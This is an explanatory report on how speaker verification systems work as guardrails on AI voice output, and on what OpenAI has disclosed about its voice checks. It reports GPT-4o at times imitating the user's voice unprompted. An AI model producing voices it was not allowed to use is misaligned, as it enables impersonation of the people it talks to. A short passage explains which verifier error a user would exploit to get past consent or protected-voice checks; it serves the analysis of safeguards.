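# How reliable are speaker verification systems as guardrails on generated audio?

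## How does a speaker verification guardrail decide?

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two speech samples come from the same person. Banks use it to check the identity of telephone customers. The customer claims an identity and speaks, and software compares the speech with a recording on file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996.

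Companies that offer synthetic speech can also use speaker verification to limit which voices their models produce. They may want limits because a cloning tool now needs only a few seconds of someone's voice to imitate it, as Gerstner notes in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), and some voice models can speak in almost any voice. A company can run a speaker verification system (a "verifier") on the model's output and cut the audio off when the voice breaks a rule. The check is a guardrail because it runs outside the model and does not rely on the model behaving as its developers intended.

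Speaker verification differs from speaker identification, spoofing detection and watermarking. Speaker identification searches a database for the owner of an unknown voice, whereas verification checks a voice against a particular candidate and gives a yes or a no. A spoofing detector judges whether speech is human or synthetic, not whose voice it is, so a perfect one would flag every output of a voice model, permitted or not. Watermarking hides a signal in generated audio that identifies the tool rather than the voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes its purpose as letting people trace the audio to the tool that made it.

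### From sound to a speaker embedding

A digital recording is a series of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 for each second of speech. These measurements differ greatly between two recordings of one person saying different things, so a verifier compares speaker embeddings instead. A speaker embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers computed from a recording, which should be similar for recordings of the same speaker and different for recordings of different speakers.

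The software first cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and computes features that summarise how the sound energy in each window is spread across low and high frequencies. For example, ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck introduced in *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), uses 25-millisecond windows, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each with 80 numbers. Two seconds of speech thus become about 200 columns of 80 numbers. The software then subtracts the clip's average from every column, which removes much of the microphone's constant effect on the sound.

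*Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification* (Wang, Lee and Liu, 2022) divides the network that follows into three parts. An encoder replaces each window's raw features with more informative ones, using neighbouring windows for context. A pooling layer then combines the sequence, whatever its length, into one fixed-size vector. The remaining layers compress that vector into the embedding, which has 192 numbers in ECAPA-TDNN.

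Pooling is the step that makes it possible to compare a three-second reply with a minute of someone reading a script. The simplest version takes an average over time. ECAPA-TDNN takes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation for each encoder feature $c$:

$$\mu_c=\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2-\mu_c^2}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of the feature in window $t$, and the weights $\alpha_{t,c}$ add up to one over the recording. The network computes the weights, so it can give little weight to windows that carry little information about the speaker. Each feature has its own weights because, as Desplanques and colleagues argue, the distinctive properties of a person's vowels and consonants show up at different moments.

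### How the network learns to tell speakers apart

The network learns during training which properties of a voice to record in the 192 numbers. The training task is classification rather than verification. Desplanques and colleagues gave their network clips from 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2, a public collection of media speech, and trained it to name the speaker of each clip. They also added six altered copies of every recording, with background noise, echo, changes of tempo or audio compression, so that the network could not rely on the sound of the room to identify the speaker.

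During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds a direction in the embedding space for each of the 5,994 training speakers. After training, developers ignore that layer and use the embedding beneath it. The network can also produce an embedding for someone who was not in the training data. Developers assume that the features that distinguish the training speakers will also distinguish new ones.

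With an ordinary classification loss the bet pays off only moderately. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Margin Matters*, point out that such a loss penalises classification errors and nothing else. It does not explicitly require that clips of one speaker sit close together, or that the clusters of different speakers keep their distance, and verification needs both. The remedy is a margin, a handicap that the network has to overcome during training. In the version that ECAPA-TDNN uses, the loss for one clip of speaker $y$ is

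$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the clip's embedding and the direction of the correct speaker, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to all the other speakers, $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ is the margin. ECAPA-TDNN has $s=30$ and $m=0.2$ radians, about 11.5 degrees.

Suppose there are only two speakers, and a clip lies 40 degrees from the right one and 45 degrees from the wrong one. Without a margin, the network gives the right speaker a probability of about 85%, and the loss is small. The margin raises the 40 degrees to 51.5 in the formula. The probability then drops to about 7%, the loss becomes large, and training keeps pulling the clip towards its own speaker and away from the other until the gap between the two angles is well above the margin. The margin applies only during training.

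When Xiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with this one and kept the network architecture the same, the equal error rate (a summary measure explained below) on a standard test fell from 3.27% to 2.24%.

More recent verifiers keep the margin but change the network that produces the embedding. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, Li, Cheng and Li (2025) started from w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech network with about 580 million parameters; ECAPA-TDNN has 6 or 15 million, depending on the version. w2v-BERT 2.0 is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from unlabelled recordings, partly by filling in hidden stretches of audio. Its training data came to 4.5 million hours in 143 languages. Li and colleagues pooled the outputs of all its layers into an embedding and trained the whole system on labelled speakers, with a margin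 of 0.2 at first and 0.5 in a last round on longer clips. Its equal error rate on the easiest standard list was 0.14%, against 0.87% for the larger ECAPA-TDNN. They could also remove about 80% of w2v-BERT 2.0's parameters while raising the error rate by only 0.04 percentage points, which matters to anyone who has to run the check on every second of a product's output.

Researchers still use ECAPA-TDNN. *MUTE* (2026), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning, uses an off-the-shelf copy with one fixed threshold to judge whether synthetic speech still matches a speaker. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes three versions of ECAPA-TDNN among the 18 public systems it compares.

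### Enrolment and the similarity score

A verifier needs a reference, which it takes from a recording called the enrolment sample. If there are several samples, the usual practice is to compute an embedding for each and average them, as Gerstner does. Averaging reduces the effect of differences in mood, wording and recording conditions. NIST tests systems with one enrolment segment or with three, each containing roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech. A developer who has hired a voice actor can record far more than that, while a user who reads out a consent statement will usually supply less.

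New audio goes through the same network, and the verifier compares the two embeddings by the angle between them. If $e$ is the enrolment embedding and $t$ the embedding of the new audio, the similarity score is the cosine of that angle:

$$\text{score}(e,t)=\frac{e\cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. With two numbers instead of 192, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 divided by 5 × 5, or 0.96. Doubling the second to (8, 6) leaves the score at 0.96, because the score depends only on the vectors' directions. Perpendicular embeddings such as (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0, and scores can range from −1 to 1.

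Older verifiers passed the embeddings to a second statistical model, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which had to learn from labelled data how much one person's embeddings vary and how much people differ from one another. Wang and colleagues attributed the move to plain cosine scores to margin training. For an older network trained with the ordinary loss, using PLDA instead of cosine scoring cut the equal error rate from 6.86% to 3.23%. For ECAPA-TDNN, it raised the rate from 1.28% to 1.91%, because margin training had already removed most of the variation within each speaker that PLDA corrects for. A simplified PLDA still beat cosine by about 11% on average, but cosine needs no training data of its own, and that seems to have been enough to make it the default.

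The procedure of Shangguan and colleagues allows long recordings to be cut into chunks, whose embeddings are averaged before scoring. A guardrail on live speech must instead score short stretches as they appear, so it makes many more decisions, each based on less speech.

### Thresholds and the two errors

To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold, and the verifier treats two samples as the same speaker when their score is above it. ISO/IEC (2022) cautions in the international standard for biometric vocabulary that confirming a claim this way shows only that the score passed the threshold, not that the claim is true.

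A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept occurs when it judges different speakers to be the same, and a false reject when it judges the same speaker to be different. Twenty invented scores illustrate how moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

- Ten pairs from the same speaker: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.67, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.35
- Ten pairs from different speakers: 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, −0.02

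The two groups overlap. One same-speaker pair, at 0.35, scores lower than two of the different-speaker pairs, so no threshold gets everything right.

| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.42 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At 0.42, both rates are 10%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER), which most speaker verification papers report first. In real test sets, the rates may cross without ever being exactly equal, and ISO/IEC notes that one then has to interpolate.

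The EER is convenient because it reduces a verifier to one number. It also has two features that matter for a guardrail. Researchers find it by sweeping the threshold across test pairs whose true answers they know, while a working guardrail has to fix its threshold beforehand and live with it on audio that nobody has labelled. And there is no particular reason to operate at the point where the two errors are equally frequent. NIST instead scores systems by a weighted cost, which in the present terms is

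$$C(\theta)=C_{FR}\,P_{same}\,P_{FR}(\theta)+C_{FA}\,(1-P_{same})\,P_{FA}(\theta)$$

with $\theta$ now standing for the threshold, $C_{FR}$ and $C_{FA}$ for the cost of each error, $P_{FR}$ and $P_{FA}$ for the error rates, and $P_{same}$ for the expected share of same-speaker pairs. One of NIST's two settings puts both costs at 1 and the share at 1%, so that a given false accept rate weighs 99 times as much as an equal false reject rate. On the twenty scores above, the threshold of 0.42 then costs 0.1 and the threshold of 0.50 costs 0.002. The "equal" point is fifty times worse.

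A cosine score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that the speakers are the same, and a threshold that suits one network may not suit another. NIST avoids the problem by having systems report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the audio is if the target person is speaking than if somebody else is. Desplanques and colleagues partly addressed it by rescaling each cosine score against the scores that the same embeddings got with a group of unrelated speakers. This keeps a voice that resembles everyone a little from getting inflated scores. Rescaled and raw scores need different thresholds, even when they come from the same network.

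### Three rules and what an error means under each

So far the verifier has only classified two voices as the same or different. Whether the guardrail allows or blocks a match depends on the rule the developer wants to enforce.

A preset-voice rule requires the output to match one of the voices that the developer has approved. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier with this aim, which blocks speech that does not match the preset voice in use. The enrolment samples are the developer's own, and the rule forbids every other voice without having to list them.

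A blocked-voice rule allows any voice except those of people on a protected list. In 2024 OpenAI called for a "no-go voice list" to cover prominent figures, according to PYMNTS. The verifier has to compare each output with everyone on the list, and every comparison is another chance of a false accept. If each comparison had a false accept rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, a guardrail with 100 people on its list would block about 9.5% of harmless voices. Checking against a list brings verification closer to identification, for which ISO/IEC likewise notes that the rate of false hits depends on the number of references in the database.

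The third possibility is a consent-match rule, which lets a user clone a voice only if the sample matches a consent recording by the same person. OpenAI also asked for this, as a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. The verifier checks the sample that the user uploads, before the model generates any speech.

A guardrail can make two errors, which are distinct from the verifier's. It can let a forbidden voice through (a missed violation) or block a permitted one (a false alarm). NIST documents use "false alarm" differently, to mean the verifier's false accept. Which verifier error causes which guardrail error depends on the rule.

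| Rule | A false accept by the verifier is | A false reject by the verifier is | Raising the threshold brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset-voice | a missed violation: an unapproved voice passes as the approved one | a false alarm: the approved voice gets cut off | fewer missed violations, more false alarms |
| Consent-match | a missed violation: a clone goes ahead without the person's consent | a false alarm: the service refuses people their own voice | fewer missed violations, more false alarms |
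| Blocked-voice | a false alarm: an innocent voice gets blocked | a missed violation: a protected person's voice gets out | more missed violations, fewer false alarms |

Biometrics has long had to deal with this reversal. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* gives the example of someone who truthfully claims never to have registered in a database. If the system wrongly finds a match, it turns an honest person away. The ISO/IEC vocabulary therefore uses "false match" for a comparison that wrongly finds a match and "false acceptance" for wrongly accepting a claim. What speech engineers usually call a false accept is, strictly, a false match.

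Because of this reversal, raising the threshold makes a preset-voice check stricter but a blocked-voice check more lenient. For the same twenty scores and a threshold of 0.50, the preset-voice check stops all ten unapproved voices but also interrupts the approved voice two times in ten. The blocked-voice check doesn't wrongly stop any other voices, but it misses the protected person's voice two times in ten. If the threshold is lowered to 0.30, the blocked-voice check catches all ten imitations but wrongly stops three other voices, while the preset-voice check lets three of the ten unapproved voices through.

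A cloning service that uses both a consent check and a protected list therefore needs two thresholds, even if one network computes all the scores. If the thresholds are 0.50 for consent and 0.30 for the list, a score of 0.40 is too low to pass the consent check but high enough to be blocked by the protected list. These results are consistent because the score measures resemblance and doesn't establish identity.

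A determined user would also exploit a different error under each rule. To get past a consent check, the user needs the verifier to score two different people as the same speaker, which is a false accept. To get past a protected list, the user needs a voice that listeners take for the famous person but that the verifier scores as a stranger's, which is a false reject. A low false accept rate is therefore evidence about the consent check but little evidence about the protected list, for which the false reject rate is the relevant figure.

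## What have developers disclosed about these checks?

The most detailed public account of a voice check is in OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, and it concerns a preset-voice rule. GPT-4o handles text and sound in one neural network and powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. In the system card, a document describing a model's risks and the developer's safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that voice generation includes producing a human-sounding voice from a short clip of someone speaking. A user might exploit that ability for fraud, and the model could also use it without being asked.

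During testing, GPT-4o rarely answered in a voice like the user's. OpenAI published a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. The company linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible user messages, which tend to occur when someone coughs or uses hands-free mode in a noisy car.

### How OpenAI held GPT-4o to its preset voices

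OpenAI first used training to control the model's voice. It placed a sample of the intended voice in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions to the model. In all the audio examples for post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, the ideal answer used that voice. The model therefore learned to take its voice from the system message. It occasionally picked up the user's voice instead, possibly because that voice is also in the conversation, though OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism.

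In addition to the training, OpenAI uses a separate classifier to enforce the preset-voice rule while GPT-4o generates audio. OpenAI acknowledges that unintentional imitation "still exists as a weakness of the model" and relies on the classifier to end the conversation when it happens.

OpenAI defines the classifier's task in two slightly different ways. It first describes the forbidden voices as those outside the approved list of preset voices, then as all voices except the one in use. Under the first definition, the model could switch from one actor's voice to another's without triggering the classifier, and a stranger's voice would pass if it resembled any preset. OpenAI probably applied the stricter second definition, since it counted other preset voices as deviations in its tests. Neither definition addresses whether a preset voice itself sounds too much like somebody else, which was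 the complaint about ChatGPT's "Sky" voice.

### The precision and recall figures

OpenAI measured the classifier's performance "over a conversation" and reported two numbers for each language group.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier flagged, so 1.0 means it missed none. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, so at 0.96, four in every hundred flags were false alarms. OpenAI describes this recall as catching 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the system voice, according to its internal evaluations.

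The company does not define "meaningful". If its evaluators did not count slight changes of voice as meaningful, the 100% figure partly results from the definition.

The deviations in the test set included audio in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The clips with a voice from the prompt are the most informative, because they reproduce the failure that testers had run into. The other preset voices are probably easier to detect, since a company offering several voices has reason to make them distinct. The human recordings may be easier still, because they differ from GPT-4o's output in more than the speaker, and a classifier could pick up on the room or the microphone. OpenAI does not mention any borderline cases, such as a voice that gradually moves away from the preset or a stranger who sounds much like the actor.

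OpenAI warns in footnotes that the system may block too much when the conversation is not in English and may disconnect more conversations than necessary, which it calls "a product quality and usability issue". The table shows a small drop in precision, from 0.96 in English to 0.95 in other languages, which means about 53 false alarms instead of 42 for every 1,000 deviations caught.

The figures are averages over a sample from roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, and OpenAI notes that performance will differ among them. If the flags were spread evenly over 20 languages, an overall precision of 0.95 could mean 0.96 in nineteen of them and 0.76 in the last, where nearly one disconnection in four would be a mistake.

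OpenAI engaged more than 100 outside red teamers, people who search a model for failures, who together spoke 45 languages. When it reused their recordings to test its safeguards, it found discrepancies between languages in what a footnote calls the "speaker match classifier". It does not name the languages, give the size of the gaps, or say whether it closed them before publishing the figures.

### What is missing from the GPT-4o card

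Several omissions limit what a reader can conclude from the two numbers.

- OpenAI does not give the number of test samples. A recall of 1.0 on 30 deviations is much weaker evidence than a recall of 1.0 on 30,000.
- It does not give the share of violations in the test set, without which precision cannot be converted into a false alarm rate. Take a test with 1,000 deviations, full recall and a precision of 0.96, which implies about 42 false alarms. With 1,000 harmless conversations in the test, the classifier wrongly stopped 4.2% of them. With 10,000, it wrongly stopped 0.42%.
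- The threshold is missing, and so is any curve that would show what other thresholds would have done. A result with no missed violations and some false alarms suggests that OpenAI chose a strict setting.
- There is no figure for the delay before the classifier blocks a voice.
- The design of the classifier is unknown, including which recordings it uses as a reference for each preset voice.

The delay matters because GPT-4o takes only 320 milliseconds on average to respond. If the classifier held back the first two seconds of every reply to judge them, users would wait about seven times as long. If the audio plays while the classifier works, the user hears the wrong voice until the block takes effect. OpenAI counted catches by conversation, so a block after a minute would presumably have counted the same as a block after half a second.

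The phrase "speaker match classifier" suggests a comparison with a reference voice, but OpenAI does not say that the classifier is an off-the-shelf speaker verifier like ECAPA-TDNN. A company that allows only a few preset voices could instead train a classifier on those voices alone. Such a classifier might do better on the presets than any general verifier, but it might also fail on different inputs. Published error rates for public verifiers are therefore indirect evidence about OpenAI's classifier.

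In the card, OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor input audio and interruptions while the model was speaking weakened its safety behaviour. The accidental imitations occurred in similar conditions. OpenAI did not break down the classifier's precision and recall by noise level, so it is unclear whether the classifier performs equally well in those conditions.

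### GPT-Live

In July 2026 OpenAI switched the default in ChatGPT Voice to GPT-Live, a new family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) has two sentences on the choice of voice, which state that GPT-Live is for conversation rather than impersonation, and that in ChatGPT it uses predefined voices and has safeguards that prevent it from imitating a real person. There are nine predefined voices. OpenAI does not say what the safeguards are or whether they include the GPT-4o classifier.

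The new design may also make voice checks harder, because GPT-Live can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking, and a verifier would have only a fraction of a second of audio to check.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how internal and external red teamers tested the models without any system-level safeguards, beginning with versions that had not yet had safety training. Impersonation was one of their topics. OpenAI reports that the early findings showed some areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, to be "policy-compliant by default". It then concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm.

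If the finding holds, the model rarely generates audio that a guardrail would have to block. That would improve on GPT-4o, which needed its classifier because of an acknowledged weakness. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts the red teamers made or how they judged whether a voice resembled someone. The red teamers also worked without system-level safeguards, so their sessions could not test a voice check.

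In the card, OpenAI gives no precision, recall or other figure for voice matching. The scores it does report are for the content of the replies. For example, on deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for handling emotional reliance and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had scored the audio itself in the voice tests and scored other replies from their text alone.

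OpenAI's next major announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026), introduces a broader selection of voices for outside developers, across accents, dialects and languages. It reports results for interruptions, response delays and customer-service tasks, but none for whether the model keeps to the selected voice. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1.

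### The proposed list of protected voices

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a single 15-second sample. In the post announcing the preview, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI recommended that any broad deployment of such technology include a "no-go voice list" to recognise and block new voices that are too similar to a prominent person's.

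Under this wording, the check would happen when someone creates a voice. The wording does not specify who counts as prominent, how similar is too similar, or who would hold the reference recordings. OpenAI did not claim to be running such a list. The safeguards it described as already in place were contract terms for its test partners and measures applied after a voice was created. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

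AIwire (2024) called OpenAI's openness about misuse an encouraging start, but expected the real challenges to emerge once the public had access. By the autumn of 2026, the public had some of that access. According to OpenAI's documentation for custom voices, all its API customers can use "prompt-to-voice", which creates a new voice from a written description of qualities such as pitch, accent and texture. Each organisation can create up to 100 voices this way.

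Of the three rules, only a blocked-voice rule suits this feature, because the voice is new and there is no preset to compare it with and no recorded speaker to give consent. OpenAI's documentation mentions no list of protected voices and no comparison with real people. OpenAI tells users not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, but a description could still produce a celebrity's voice by accident, and OpenAI cautions that the voices "aren't guaranteed to be unique".

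### Consent checks

OpenAI says that customers who create a voice from a recording must upload two files. In the first, the voice actor reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to a synthetic version of it. The second is the sample for the model to copy. The service rejects the request if the voices in the two files don't match or if the actor departs from the script.

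The documentation gives no threshold or error rates, but it does show that the check may be based on very little speech. The English sentence has 21 words, which take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary pace. The sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, although OpenAI recommends recordings of 10 to 60 seconds. By comparison, the shortest enrolment segments in NIST's evaluations contain roughly ten seconds of speech.

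Microsoft also requires a spoken statement from the person whose voice a customer wants to synthesise. Speakers give their first and last names and name the company that will use the recordings. OpenAI's sentence includes neither the speaker's name nor the customer's, so the recording alone would not show who agreed to what. Microsoft also requires the statement to be in the same language as the training recordings, which would spare a verifier from comparing a voice across languages. OpenAI's instructions do not mention such a requirement.

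A spoken statement is evidence of consent only if the person who made it is also the person in the sample. Speaker verification is meant to establish this. But in the post that called for voice authentication of the original speaker, OpenAI also urged banks to phase out voice-based authentication because synthetic voices had become so convincing. A match doesn't prove that a living person spoke the words in either setting. The two positions are compatible if the cloning service has further protections. For example, OpenAI limits custom voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who apply through its sales team, and to 20 voices per organisation.

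A consent check also runs only once, before the voice exists. OpenAI's instructions describe no later comparison between the generated speech and the voice the customer registered, so the check does not protect against voice drift during a conversation.

### Checks on uploads

Platforms that publish recordings can also compare voices. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reports that YouTube has added voice biometrics to its system for finding deepfakes that use a creator's likeness. Voice is an additional layer intended to make matches more accurate, so the system does not have to rely on voice alone.

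YouTube checks the videos people upload, rather than speech as its own model generates it. This gives it an advantage over a guardrail on live speech, because a finished video can supply minutes of audio and the check doesn't have to run in real time. It can also catch a clone regardless of which company's tool produced it. But by then the imitation already exists, and whoever made it can post it elsewhere.

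### Which claims can outsiders test?

Access decides most of this. The table covers OpenAI's products, for which there is the most documentation.

| Claim | Who could test it | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's classifier catches all meaningful deviations | OpenAI, or someone with access to the classifier | recall, once OpenAI defines "meaningful" |
| GPT-Live does not imitate real people | any user, in part | how often a wrong voice reaches the user |
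| The custom voice service rejects mismatched speakers | approved customers | false accepts and false rejects |
| OpenAI's tool recognises its watermarked audio | anyone | missed and mistaken detections |

The watermark is the easiest check to test. According to OpenAI, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026, and a public tool can detect it. A researcher can run a thousand GPT-Live clips through the tool to count missed watermarks, then run recordings from other sources to count false detections. These counts would not show whose voice is in the clips.

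An approved customer could also test the consent check experimentally by recruiting consenting speakers, submitting pairs of recordings from the same person and from different people, and comparing the service's decisions with the known answers. Every accepted pair creates a voice, so the cap of 20 voices would slow down a large study, but a small one would still be possible.

An outsider sees only the end result of the preset-voice check. A researcher could record many hours of conversation and use a public verifier to score the model's speech against its preset voice, much as Moshi's developers tested that speech model for voice consistency. The scores would measure how often a wrong voice gets past both the model's training and the guardrail. The researcher could not calculate the guardrail's recall, because the deviations it had blocked could not be counted.

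False alarms are hard to count. OpenAI explains in the system card that GPT-Live can also end a conversation over unsafe content, so a user who gets cut off may not be able to tell whether the voice or the words caused it.

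## How low are the error rates, and when do they rise?

Speaker verifiers now make almost no mistakes on the best-known public test, which uses VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos, mainly in English. Early systems had equal error rates of 7.8% and 8.8% on it, according to *Exploring wav2vec 2.0 on speaker verification and language identification* (2020). In 2025, the w2v-BERT 2.0 verifier of Li and colleagues reached 0.14%, or one mistake in about 700 comparisons, on VoxCeleb1-O, the easiest of the three standard lists of test pairs. Calibrating the scores lowered the rate to 0.12%. On VoxCeleb1-H, a harder list that pairs speakers of the same sex and nationality, the rate was 0.73% before calibration and 0.55% after.

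These rates depend heavily on the recordings. Li and colleagues also trained and tested a version of their system on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese celebrity speech in genres such as interviews, drama and singing. Its equal error rate was 4.67%, 33 times the VoxCeleb1-O figure.

### OpenSVBench

Shangguan and colleagues built OpenSVBench to test public verifiers in conditions that VoxCeleb1 hardly covers. The benchmark has 9.15 million trials, each a pair of recordings already labeled as having the same speaker or different speakers. The trials come from 16 public collections and form 26 sets in 11 scenario groups. The groups cover variations in speech, such as short clips, accents and dialects, changes of language, unusual speaking styles and voices that have aged between recordings, as well as recording conditions such as distant microphones, background noise and people talking over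 one another.

The team ran 18 public systems on every set without further training. They computed an equal error rate for each set, averaged the rates within each group, and then averaged across the 11 groups. The best system was a w2v-BERT 2.0 verifier trained on the same collections as Li and colleagues' best version. It averaged 9.96%, about 70 times the 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O. The next four systems averaged between 10.53% and 11.31%, and the weakest three between 23% and 26%.

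A guardrail with one fixed threshold would do worse than this on the same mixture of recordings, because each of the 26 sets has its own equal-error threshold. But Shangguan and colleagues used raw cosine scores, and a developer could probably reduce errors by calibrating the scores or rescaling them against other speakers. Li and colleagues removed about a quarter of the errors on VoxCeleb1-H with corrections of this kind.

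The hardest group was genre shift, in which the two recordings come from different types of media. The strongest systems had equal error rates of 26–27% on this group, hardly better than the 27.4% average across all 18 systems. On accent and dialect, the strongest systems had rates of 20–22%, against an average of 24.8%.

The 26–27% can't be attributed to genre alone, because all the genre-shift trials come from CN-Celeb, while the strongest systems were trained on VoxCeleb and similar material. Two of the 18 systems use the same network design, CAM++, but were trained on different data, and their results suggest how much the data matter.

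| Scenario group | CAM++ trained on VoxCeleb2 | CAM++ trained on a large Chinese collection |
|---|---|---|
| Genre shift | 29.6% | 16.9% |
| Channel and device | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| Accent and dialect | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Overlapping speakers | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Noise and echo | 6.5% | 23.5% |
| Ageing | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| Average of all 11 groups | 13.4% | 15.2% |

The two systems' average error rates differ by less than two percentage points, but on audio with noise and echo, one makes more than three times as many errors as the other. Even with Chinese training data, the error rate under genre shift is high, at 16.9%.

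Rankings also change between trial sets that supposedly test the same thing. Shangguan and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the 18 systems rank in the same order on both sets and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 between the two sets on ageing, but 0.13 between CN-Celeb and VoxCeleb1-E, which both contain ordinary media speech. A developer therefore learns very little from a verifier's top VoxCeleb score about how it will rank on different material.

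Part of the reason may be that some test speech came from the same sources as the systems' training data. Fourteen of the systems had trained on VoxCeleb data, and on ordinary media speech their error rates averaged 2.24% on VoxCeleb1 but 16.09% on CN-Celeb. A system trained on CN-Celeb instead had error rates of 7.47% on CN-Celeb and 8.21% on VoxCeleb1. This overlap makes the VoxCeleb results look better, but it doesn't determine the overall ranking. When Shangguan and colleagues removed the VoxCeleb trial sets, the best system's average error rate rose only from 9.96% to 10.44%.

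### How much speech does a verifier need?

Clip length matters most for a guardrail that has to check a voice while the model is still generating audio. In OpenSVBench, the average equal error rate fell from 31.2% at half a second to 4.7% at three seconds on VoxCeleb clips, and from 36.1% to 15.6% on CN-Celeb clips.

A half-second clip gives the network about 50 windows to pool, and they may cover only a syllable or two, so the embedding depends a good deal on which sounds the speaker made. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments in which x-vectors, an older type of speaker embedding, retained information about the sentences, words and individual speech sounds in a recording. In a longer clip, differences between sounds tend to average out.

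The OpenSVBench averages include some weak systems, so they overstate a good verifier's error rate on short clips. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual systems. The table gives equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN and for ReDimNet-B4, a newer network of similar size.

| Length of clip | ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1-O | ReDimNet-B4, VoxCeleb1-O | ReDimNet-B4, CN-Celeb |
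|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 18.6% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
| 1 second | 7.4% | 4.2% | 17.6% |
| 2 seconds | 2.9% | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| Full recording | 1.0% | 0.6% | 7.5% |

Waiting for more audio lowers the error rate much more on VoxCeleb than on CN-Celeb. As the audio lengthens from half a second to two seconds, ReDimNet-B4's error rate falls by a factor of seven on VoxCeleb1-O but by less than half on CN-Celeb. The developer of a voice model that always talks like a calm assistant can hope for results like those on VoxCeleb, but CN-Celeb seems the safer guide if the model also whispers, sings and acts.

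The equal error rate may understate how badly verifiers do on very short clips. Yin and colleagues also report the minimum detection cost, a form of the weighted cost that NIST uses. A verifier that ignores the audio has a cost of 1. On half-second clips from VoxCeleb1-O, ReDimNet-B4 had a cost of 1.00, so under those weights it was no better than ignoring the audio, although its equal error rate was only 11.3%. At one second, its cost was 0.40. Yin and colleagues' new network did better at half a second, with a cost of 0.79 and an equal error rate of 9.1%.

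Training on short speech lowers error rates at these lengths. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one-second clips against five-second enrolment samples, which is closer to a guardrail's task than comparing two short clips. Three standard networks had equal error rates between 3.9% and 4.8% on VoxCeleb1-O. Adding one-second clips to the training data, and a loss that trains part of the embedding mainly on short speech, lowered the rates to between 3.3% and 3.7%.

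Some training lowers a verifier's error rate on full recordings but raises it on short clips. A common last step is to fine-tune the network on longer clips with a larger margin, as Li and colleagues did before reaching 0.14%. When Jung and colleagues applied this step to ECAPA-TDNN, its error rate on full recordings fell from 1.08% to 0.94%, but its rate on one-second clips rose from 4.84% to 5.67%. The best verifier on the standard test may therefore not be the best one to run on a live stream. A baseline in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) had an error rate of 2.4% on three-second clips but 18.4% on one-second clips.

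### Waiting longer or deciding sooner

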